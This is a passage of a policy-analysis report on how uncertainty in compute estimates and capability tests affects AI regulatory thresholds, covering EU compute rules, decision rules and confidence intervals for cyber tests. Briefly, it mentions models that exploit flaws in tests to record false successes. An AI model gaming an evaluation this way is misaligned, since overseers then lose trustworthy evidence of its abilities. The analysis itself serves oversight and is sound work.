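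Inspectors can also keep simple acceptance and cap the uncertainty. According to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, a verdict is "worthless" if nobody considered measurement uncertainty at any stage. In one of its examples, a vehicle passes a limit of 2,200 kg if it weighs less than that on equipment accurate to within 100 kg, and fails otherwise, so even a light vehicle fails if weighed on less accurate equipment. In another, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and one in between gets the result "Retest".

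All these calculations treat the reading as nearly the only evidence. Prior knowledge about the items also affects how often inspectors err. OIML describes a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band lets through only one of the ten bad resistors, but it also rejects seven good ones, so almost half of the rejected resistors were fine. If the factory rarely made resistors close to the limits, there would be fewer mistakes of either kind. AI developers are less able to avoid close cases, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Unless capabilities jump, a series of models that starts well below a threshold will pass through the region where tests can't show which side of it a model is on.

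A guard band covers only errors that someone has estimated. The guide applies to measurements of a single, well-defined quantity, already corrected for known systematic errors, and it treats the legal limit as fixed. OIML notes that doubts about the consequences of a wrong decision, common in food safety and environmental protection, bear "no relation" to measurement uncertainty. The proxy gap in AI is also unrelated to measurement uncertainty, so widening the guard band does not close it.

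### Who gains from poor measurement

A decision rule also affects how carefully people measure. When the police need 99.9% confidence, replacing the 2% radar with the 10% radar raises the ticketing speed from 107 to 145 km/h. Drivers would benefit from the less precise radar, but they don't choose which one the police use. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, so they benefit from poor measurement when the rule resolves doubt in their favour.

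If doubt counts against the developer, the developer has a reason to measure more precisely. In the M = 9F row, a driver who wants to travel at 95 km/h would get a ticket with the 10% radar but not with the 2% radar, and so has a reason to pay for the better one. A developer facing an upper-end rule and a 20% threshold has the same incentive. Two successes in 20 attempts trigger the duty, but 20 in 200 do not, because the upper end falls to about 15%. The American limit on marine mammal deaths in fisheries creates a similar incentive by using a deliberately low estimate of the population, which better surveys can raise.

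Under simple acceptance, a developer's incentive to measure precisely depends on which side of the line it expects its model to be. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% and the threshold is 20%. If the standard error is two percentage points, the chance of a reading below the threshold is under 1%. If it is ten points, the chance is 31%. Noise therefore helps developers whose models are over the threshold, while causing false alarms for those with safe models. A cap on uncertainty, such as the one in the vehicle example, removes most of this advantage. A "retest" outcome can also help, provided the safeguards apply during the retest. Otherwise a developer could avoid them by retesting until the model was obsolete.

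Reducing measurement uncertainty can reduce both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. In one of OIML's simple-acceptance examples, cutting the uncertainty to a fifth lowers the share of items wrongly rejected from 1.5% to 0.07% and the share wrongly accepted from 0.1% to 0.04%. OIML adds that whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on its price.

Making the developer bear the burden of doubt also has weaknesses. It rewards narrow intervals, even inaccurate ones. A developer could run 20,000 attempts with poor prompting and obtain a very precise estimate that is far too low. If safeguards cost less than good tests, a developer may adopt the safeguards and never find out what its model can do. That protects the public against an undetected threshold crossing, but it leaves other companies and governments with little evidence to act on, as Anthropic found with its biological safeguards.

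The cost-ratio rule takes the evidence as given, so it leaves these effects out. In work on the burden of proof, Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, contrasts decisions that trade off two kinds of error, such as medical treatment, with legal settings where a main purpose is to influence behaviour beforehand. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues similarly that the standard of proof in common-law countries may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, even though it doesn't minimise expected error. By the same reasoning, a regulator might count somewhat more of the doubt against developers than F/(F + M) would justify, because this leads them to produce better evidence.

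### The case for exact lines

The calculations so far assume that the line is known and only the measurement is uncertain. When a policy uses words such as "significantly help", the line itself is uncertain. Legal scholars have studied this problem as a choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what they did. For example, a ban on releasing listed chemicals is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard.

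Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to study the chemicals first. Standards take more work to use, because each company has to predict how a court will judge its conduct and the court then has to judge it. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, since they can easily find out what it requires. A later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), concludes that rules tend to be better for frequent activities, and standards for activities so varied that any particular situation is rare. Thousands of dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids, so it is worth studying those fluids once and writing a rule, whereas a study of a chemical that hardly anyone uses might never be needed.

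A standard has advantages for frontier AI because few companies train models near 10²⁵ FLOP, and each new model may raise dangers that nobody listed in advance. But a compute threshold lets every smaller developer see, with almost no effort, that the heavier duties don't apply to it. On Kaplow's reasoning, it is probably best to use an exact line to decide which companies are covered and a more flexible standard to judge their models. The EU's law comes close to this by combining a compute threshold with a requirement to assess and reduce systemic risk.

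Kaplow points out that rules can be subtler than standards. Tax codes are rules, and they draw finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax. A standard can also become more like a rule without any change in its wording. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study, companies can read the study and plan around it. Publishing provisional cut-offs, as SaferAI's reviewers asked one developer to do, would make a capability threshold more like a rule in much the same way.

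The case for exact lines is weaker when people can get around them. Kaplow notes that precise tax rules can make evasion easier, so some vagueness may be useful there. Similarly, a developer can avoid a compute threshold if it can reach the same capability with slightly less compute. Precision can also cause problems for self-reporting, which suits AI because developers know their own models far better than a regulator does. Under more precise rules, some companies gather information only to decide how best to describe what they have already done.

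Kaplow's comparison also mainly concerns penalties for past conduct. Many AI thresholds work more like licences, since the decision comes before release. He writes that a careful individual judgement is worth more in such cases because it directly changes what happens next, and that it matters less whether people could have predicted the judgement. This favours standards for release decisions, as long as someone other than the developer applies them.

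### How uncertain law changes behaviour

Vague law can make companies either too careless or too cautious. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, models a company that chooses how much risk to take without knowing exactly how much a court will allow.

Suppose, for example, that a company's activity causes expected harm of $100 million, and there is a 50% chance that a court will find it over the line and make it pay for all the harm. Taking slightly more risk would earn the company another $4 million and cause another $4 million in expected harm, so its current level of risk is already right for society. The extra risk would also raise the chance of liability by five percentage points. The company would then expect to pay $2 million for half of the additional harm, plus $5 million for another 5% of the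 original $100 million. Its expected damages would rise by $7 million for a gain of $4 million, so it has reason to be more cautious than it should be.

If the extra risk raised the chance of liability by only one point, the expected damages would be $3 million, and the company would take too much risk. In general, with L for the expected harm, q for the chance of liability, and L′ and q′ for how fast each grows as the company takes more risk, there is too much caution when

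q′ × L > (1 − q) × L′

and too little when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the benefit to the company of lowering its chance of paying anything. The right side is the additional harm that it expects to escape paying for.

Too much caution is therefore likely when penalties are heavy and a little more care makes a finding of liability much less likely. Kaplow's example is doctors who practise overly defensive medicine. Calfee and Craswell find that companies that dislike risk lean further towards caution. Too little caution is likely when enforcement is weak or penalties are small. In the example with a five-point increase, a fixed fine would have to be $80 million to give the right incentive, since 5% of $80 million is $4 million. California's maximum is only $1 million per violation, although a developer may also fear lawsuits and damage to its reputation. On these figures,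 vague wording in AI law is more likely to produce too little caution than too much.

In the model, neither problem arises when the line is known and set at the right level, and the company complies exactly. This is the strongest argument for a single number, but it holds only if the number is set correctly. An exact compute threshold would make developers comply exactly with a limit that predicts danger poorly. A regulator who can't remove the uncertainty can make the stated line stricter or looser. Calfee and Craswell find that companies usually adjust their behavior in the same direction, but by less than the line moves.

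Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, suggest that large companies may prefer clear law even when it is less favourable to them. More uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove of what they did, and they can recover little of the resulting loss by changing their behaviour. Vagueness is therefore a risk to a company when a regulator decides what a word like "significantly" means, but AI companies have an incentive to word their own frameworks vaguely because they interpret those frameworks themselves.

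### One line or several duties

When a rule draws a single line, a tiny difference in a measurement can decide whether a company owes nothing or the full amount. This jump creates much of the pressure to be too cautious and much of the temptation to dispute the measurement. One remedy in liability law is to charge a company only for the harm beyond what the limit allowed, so that a slight breach costs very little. Kaplow cites Kahan's argument that such a rule would not lead to excessive caution.

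Calfee and Craswell show that removing the jump entirely goes too far when the line is uncertain. In the example, the company would expect to pay only half of the additional $4 million in harm, so it would take more risk. The best penalty for a slight breach is $40 million, compared with $100 million under full liability and nothing under the incremental rule. This penalty adds $2 million to the expected cost of the extra risk, making it equal to the gain. The $40 million figure depends on the invented numbers, but the model gives some support to reducing the jump without removing it.

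The usual way to soften the jump at an AI threshold is to divide the duties into tiers. Suppose full safeguards cost a developer $100 million and apply above a success rate of 20% on some test. If a model measures right at the line, there is about an even chance that its true rate is on the other side, and $100 million depends on which side it is. If a regulator instead requires safeguards costing $25 million at each of four lines, at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, only $25 million depends on it. But there are then four lines to dispute, and more results fall near one. If the test has a standard error of five percentage points, any reading from zero to 50% is within two standard errors of a line, compared with only those from 10% to 30% under the single line.

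More tiers also cost more to write and enforce. Kaplow argues that finer distinctions are worth most when the harm varies widely and information is cheap to get, and may not be worth it when only the company can learn the facts cheaply. Dangerous capabilities vary widely, which favours tiers, but a regulator would struggle to prove which of four adjacent tiers a model belongs in. Some duties can't be divided. A company can test more or spend more on security, but it can't partly publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or take them back once they are published.

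A regulator could also keep one capability line and attach different duties to different probabilities of having crossed it. The cost-ratio rule supports this, because the harm from a mistake depends on the duty. Sending a regulator a needless notice does very little harm. If failing to send a necessary one would be 99 times worse, the company should send it once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1%. Extra testing might be worthwhile above 10%, and a long delay only above 50%. OpenAI's framework does something similar in words rather than numbers, by tying testing and safeguards to different degrees of likelihood. Tying duties to probabilities avoids adding capability lines, but people can dispute the probabilities, and an outsider can check them only if the company has committed to a method for calculating them.

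### When nobody knows the costs

One objection to the cost-ratio rule is that nobody knows M or F for a catastrophe. M depends on the disaster's probability as well as its size, because crossing a capability threshold doesn't make a disaster certain. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, has a 1% chance of happening if a company releases a model over the line without safeguards, and is half as likely with them. M is then $500 million. If needless safeguards and delay would cost $50 million, the company should apply safeguards when the probability that its model is over the line exceeds about 9%. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% instead, that cutoff rises to 50%, and if it is 10%, the cutoff falls to about 1%. An honest expert might not be able to choose among these figures, and a company could pick whichever suited it.

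Any rule for acting on uncertain evidence implies a ratio between the harm of a missed crossing (M) and the harm of a false alarm (F), even if nobody has estimated either. A company that compares its best guess with the line has in effect chosen M = F, which in this example is right only at the most reassuring of the three estimates. Stating the ratio lets other people dispute it. They may find it easier to judge whether a missed crossing is more than five times as bad as a false alarm than to estimate either harm, and for some results that judgment is enough to decide what to do. With two successes in 20 and a threshold of 20%, for example, any ratio above 4.6 leads to the same action.

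The reply works less well for the worst outcomes. If M is 1,000 times F, the company should act whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds 0.1%. Testers could run hundreds of attempts without a single success and still see a 1% chance that they had failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The company would then have to act every time, and the test would no longer distinguish one model from another. Someone who accepts that ratio is in effect arguing for permanent safeguards on every frontier model. That position may be sound, but it needs a serious estimate of F, including what patients, researchers and other users would lose.

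A developer bears most of the losses from a delayed release, but strangers would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Even a sincere company that chooses its own ratio is therefore likely to set M too low, which is a reason for a regulator to set the ratio or at least require companies to publish it.

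## How accurately training compute can be measured

A developer with good records can probably estimate its training compute to within 30%, while outsiders can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Both errors are small compared with the error from using compute as a proxy for capability, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. An uncertainty range on a FLOP figure would therefore help with measurement error, which is the smaller problem.

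### Two ways to count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, describe two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the share of that speed they actually reached, known as utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U.

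In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Someone who knew only the chip-hours could therefore estimate anything from 2.6 to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the developer can work out the real utilisation from its own logs.

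The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a large dense model, which uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, another of the Commission's examples, comes to 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

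The short formula can be very accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues. Larger errors come from using the wrong inputs. Some models activate only part of their network for each token, so counting all their parameters overstates the compute. Chips typically run twice as fast when the numerical precision is halved, so using the peak speed for the wrong precision can double or halve the estimate from the hardware-based method.

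### Which operations count

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces), including samples the developer discards. The count excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training.

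These rules can change the total by far more than 30%. Suppose a developer uses a model to generate ten answers for every one it keeps, then trains another model of the same size on the kept answers. Generating ten answers takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, while training on the kept answer takes six. Under the guidelines, all 26 count if the data are private, but only the six for training count if the data are publicly accessible. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

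Experts also disagree about which compute to count. If a developer combines ten models into one, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission adds up their training compute, which gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model's compute by default, which gives 10²⁵ and doesn't exceed the threshold. A 30% range around either total would not include the other.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model already classed as posing systemic risk, that is 0.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the figure for Llama. This stricter limit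 gives the modifier a good reason to estimate the original's compute.

### An estimate just below the line

The European Commission's guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result to be "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training ends. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties. But the guidelines give no confidence level for the 30% margin, so they don't specify how often the true figure may fall outside it.

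As worded, the margin is a share of the estimate. For an estimate of 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30% is 0.24 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the margin were a share of the true figure, it could be as high as 1.14 × 10²⁵, because 0.8 is 30% less than 1.14. The table compares the two readings in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Reported estimate | Possible true value, error as 30% of the estimate | Possible true value, error as 30% of the truth |
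|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 to 1.04 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.77 to 1.43 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 to 1.82 | 1.08 to 2.00 |

On the Commission's wording, any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves it unclear whether the model crossed the threshold.

The guidelines require a provider to estimate its total training compute before starting the main training run and compare that point estimate with the 10²⁵ threshold. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the provider must closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A provider with an estimate of 0.8 × 10²⁵ therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission at that stage, even though the true figure may exceed the threshold.

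The position is less clear if training has ended and the provider's best estimate is still 0.8 × 10²⁵, give or take 30%. The Act refers to the compute actually used, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. But the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that estimated carefully is probably safe unless it later learns that its model crossed the threshold and does not report this.

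The guidelines add that a provider may have to notify early if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". For an estimate of 0.8 × 10²⁵, that probability depends on the unstated confidence level of the 30% margin. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁵ is about 5% if the margin is a 95% interval and about 20% if it is one standard error. At 5%, notifying makes sense under the cost-ratio rule if missing a necessary notice is at least 19 times as bad as sending a needless one. At 20%, it makes sense if missing one is at least four times as bad. A short warning takes so little effort that it would be reasonable to require one from about 0.77 × 10²⁵, while keeping the heavier duties at 10²⁵.

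The choice of method can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers calculate both estimates and combine them using the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the lower figure. If one method gives 0.8 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.3 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The Commission didn't adopt the two-method requirement in its guidelines, so a provider in this position could choose the method that gives the lower figure, provided it believed that figure was accurate to within 30%.

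Leaving out part of the training can use up most of the margin for error. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the later stage, which improved the model's reasoning. An estimate that counted only pre-training, the earlier stage, would be about 80% of the true total, so the true total would be about 25% higher than the estimate.

### What outsiders can establish

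Outsiders usually know much less than the developer. Erben and colleagues report that the research group Epoch AI compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.4, though this varied considerably between models. Earlier work had found that the methods could differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs were guesses.

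The error can be larger when a developer publishes almost nothing. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of around 300 trillion FLOP per second. An outsider who knew only this and assumed two to four months of training at 20% to 60% utilisation, the usual ranges, would estimate between 0.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixfold spread that includes the EU threshold. Knowing the number of training tokens and active parameters would narrow the range considerably, but developers often treat both as trade secrets.

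A twofold error doesn't matter much for a model far above the threshold. If an outsider estimates 4 × 10²⁵, half of that is still clearly above it. Close to the threshold, the same error makes it very hard to prove a breach. A provider that reported 0.8 × 10²⁵ for a model that used 1.4 × 10²⁵ would be well outside the permitted margin. But two honest estimates can differ by more than those two figures do, so a regulator would need the provider's records to show that the reported figure was wrong.

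The Act lets the Commission request those records, and Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to check them. A regulator could compare the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates with each other and with the energy used during training. The study gives a tenfold disagreement as an example of an implausible one. Looking for disagreements that large would catch gross under-reporting but wouldn't help with a model near the threshold. Cloud companies could supply data on how their customers used their chips, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and a determined developer could split its work between several cloud companies. None of these checks would reliably catch a developer that falsified its records consistently. To address that problem, Erben and colleagues point to whistleblower protection and monitoring built into the chips, though such monitoring isn't available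 yet.

Publishing a range wouldn't give a regulator access to this evidence, but it could help if the provider also had to publish the inputs used to calculate the range.

### The gap between compute and capability

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened as developers have turned to other ways of improving their models.

One of these is post-training. The study estimates that one method, which trains a model on people's or other models' preferences between answers, takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 405-billion-parameter model, or 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original. The average improvement across tests was small, but the study warns that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that may matter for systemic risk. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns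 from its successes, can use much more compute, as DeepSeek's 20% suggests. A FLOP used this way may add more or less to a dangerous ability than a FLOP used for pre-training, but the threshold counts both equally.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", can create a larger gap. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses another 0.5 × 10²⁵ to produce the teacher's answers and train the student. The student's official total is 0.5 × 10²⁵, or 0.65 × 10²⁵ with the 30% margin, which is still below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 5.5 × 10²⁵. Neither total is a good measure of what the student can do, because it acquires only some of the teacher's abilities.

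A company can also get better results after training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues argue that compute used this way is outside a threshold aimed at developers, because it is used downstream. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it means a model's abilities can grow after release while its training compute stays the same.

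Better algorithms widen the gap over time, although Erben and colleagues say that measuring the rate for the largest models is prohibitively expensive. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then in less than five months a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only 0.77 × 10²⁵ FLOP. What the threshold stands for would by then have shifted by as much as the entire permitted measurement error, and the shift would keep growing.

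### What a range would add

The European Commission asks that notifications give training compute to two significant figures, with 2.3 × 10²⁵ as an example. With a 30% margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵, so the second digit suggests precision that the estimate may not have. Printing the range beside the estimate would correct that impression with almost no extra work.

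Reporting a range would help less in deciding whether a model crossed the threshold. If every provider used the same 30% margin, comparing the upper end of the range with 10²⁵ would have the same effect as comparing the point estimate with a threshold of 0.77 × 10²⁵. A range would matter more if providers had to justify their own margins. A provider with detailed logs might show that its estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ was accurate to within 5%, and so stay below the threshold, while another with the same estimate and poor records would have to notify.

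Few models would be affected either way. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If a developer's models followed that trend, their training compute would grow from 0.77 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

A regulator could also use a much wider guard band to account for the gap between compute and capability. A tenfold allowance would put the line at 10²⁴, which would bring in large numbers of models that nobody considers dangerous and still miss a small model distilled from a very capable one. Testing models directly is better, and the threshold is mainly useful for deciding which ones to test.

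### A cheap first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, so the two endorsements are not independent. A company can estimate compute before it trains a model, but it can test capabilities only once there is something to test. Training cost also rises with compute, so the threshold mainly affects well-funded developers. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

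A first filter can be crude if its mistakes can be corrected. If a provider contests its model's classification, the European Commission will consider test results as well as how far the compute exceeds 10²⁵. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that used less compute. Erben and colleagues rely on this power to answer critics such as the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones. This only partly answers them, because a provider below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, which may not learn about a capable small model until it is in use.

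Critics also object that 10²⁵ has no clear scientific basis, and Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their choice of number. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that the Commission can concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall well below the threshold. Raising the threshold would affect far more models than refining the 30% margin.

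Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it doesn't regard them as a fixed level. On that definition, the threshold should rise as the largest models grow. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when a better one appears. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall as algorithms improve, unless society's defences improved just as fast.

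The EU has considered changing its compute threshold but hasn't changed the law. In July, Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member states in September about plans to update the threshold, and that France and Germany wanted it raised. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and work on other criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities. Better criteria would do more than a new FLOP figure to narrow the proxy gap, though the Commission's order of priorities may be convenient. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would soon exceed the threshold.

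The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The compute threshold was still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without renegotiating the whole law.

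## How precisely tests and human trials measure dangerous capabilities

Testing a model directly gives better evidence of danger than measuring its training compute, but the results are much less precise. Ten runs of a hacking test can leave an uncertainty range more than 50 percentage points wide. The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology was too small to distinguish a doubling of novices' success from no effect. Publishing the range with a score is more honest than publishing the score alone, but the range leaves out errors in how testers ran the model, which can be just as large.

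### Ten runs on a simulated network

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber standard that includes a simulated network attack with 32 steps. A run counts as a success only if the model completes all of them. The table shows the results they list, with an exact 95% interval calculated from each count. GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens per run, and the other models had 100 million.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions | Exact 95% interval |
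|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April report | Not listed | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later evaluation | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

Statisticians call this interval exact, or Clopper-Pearson, because it comes straight from the formula for repeated yes-or-no trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

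C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. For GPT-5.5's result, the same calculation as in the earlier example of 2 successes in 20 gives 2.5% to 55.6%. A common shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −5% to 45%. That range starts at an impossible value and stops too low, so the shortcut is a poor choice for a safety test with few runs.

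The results for Mythos Preview show how much ten runs can vary. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 3 completions in April, and a more recent evaluation found 6. If the true rate was 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so the increase doesn't prove that the model's ability doubled or that the April testers missed half of it. Even the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is not conclusive, because two models with the same true rate of 40% would differ by four or more completions about 11% of the time.

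Counting only full completions also discards information about partial progress. Based on its ten failures alone, GPT-4o could have a true success rate as high as 31%, which is implausible for a model that completed 1.7 steps on average, even allowing for its smaller token budget. Average steps completed is a more sensitive measure when every model fails, but it doesn't distinguish between models near the top, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps. It is also less directly related to harm, since an attacker who gets two-thirds of the way through a network may have achieved little.

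### A trigger at the first success

Under the proposed standard, a model triggers extra safeguards when the lower end of its exact interval is above zero. Anterola and colleagues defend this threshold on the grounds that no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so a first completion marks a real change. They also argue that zero is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to justify.

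Those are good reasons for the line, but the confidence bound adds nothing to it, because any single success satisfies the rule. A model with a tiny success rate can therefore meet the rule with one lucky success.

The confidence interval also gives no protection against false successes, such as a run in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. It is calculated as if every recorded success were real, so someone has to read the log. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag runs in METR's tests that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. A rule that required "one completion confirmed by an independent reviewer" would deal with false successes better than a confidence bound does.

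To guard against a lucky run, the line has to be above zero. Suppose it were 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would complete two or more of ten runs about 9% of the time. That is too often to rule out luck by the usual standard, so GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 would not count as a crossing. The same model would complete three or more only about 1% of the time, so even the April result for Mythos Preview would count. With 50 runs, a model would need seven successes to lift the lower end of the range above 5%. The next table compares the proposed trigger with this stricter one for 10 and 50 runs.

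| True success rate | Any success in 10 | Any success in 50 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 7 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | 32% | 90% |

Each entry is the chance that the model triggers the safeguards. Under the proposed rule, that chance depends almost as much on the number of runs as on the model. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail to trigger the safeguards 60% of the time if the developer made ten runs, but only 8% of the time if it made 50. Anterola and colleagues say that testers must fix the number of runs in advance, which prevents a developer from stopping while the results are in its favor, but they don't say what the number should be.

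The stricter rule prevents most false alarms caused by lucky successes, but with ten runs it has about a two-thirds chance of missing a model that succeeds one time in five. With fifty runs, that chance falls to 10%. If missing a threshold crossing is much worse than a false alarm, the first-success rule is better at ten runs, even though its statistical justification is wrong.

### What ten failures can show

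Anterola and colleagues make the opposite error when they list Opus 4.6 as "below 5%", which its ten failures alone can't support. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Opus 4.5 has the same entry, and its fifteen failures are not much stronger evidence, since a model with a 5% success rate would produce them 46% of the time.

Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a success, the same count as for the radiation detector, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. (The two-sided interval in the first table is slightly stricter and would take 72.) If n is fairly large, n failures in a row rule out success rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out 1% takes 299 runs, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

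These numbers limit how strict a rule can be in practice if it puts the burden of doubt on the developer. If a developer had to show that its model's success rate was below 5%, every model in the first table would fail, including GPT-4o. Passing would take 59 runs and, at 100 million tokens each, nearly 6 billion tokens. A frontier developer could probably afford that, but it may not be able to afford 3,000 runs of a long test for every new model, and a human trial of that size is not feasible. A regulator that wants to exclude very small success rates needs other evidence, such as repeated failure at an easier step that every successful attack must include.

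### Time horizons and the shortage of hard tasks

A thousand runs on one simulated network would measure a model's success rate only on that network. Models often succeed every time at one task and fail every time at another of similar length. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore provides much less information than adding a new one. For example, if the outcomes of six runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent runs.

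METR uses a large set of software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Testers give the model six runs at each task and fit a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that an expert completes in time t, α depends on the model's ability, and β is how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which equals 2^(α/β).

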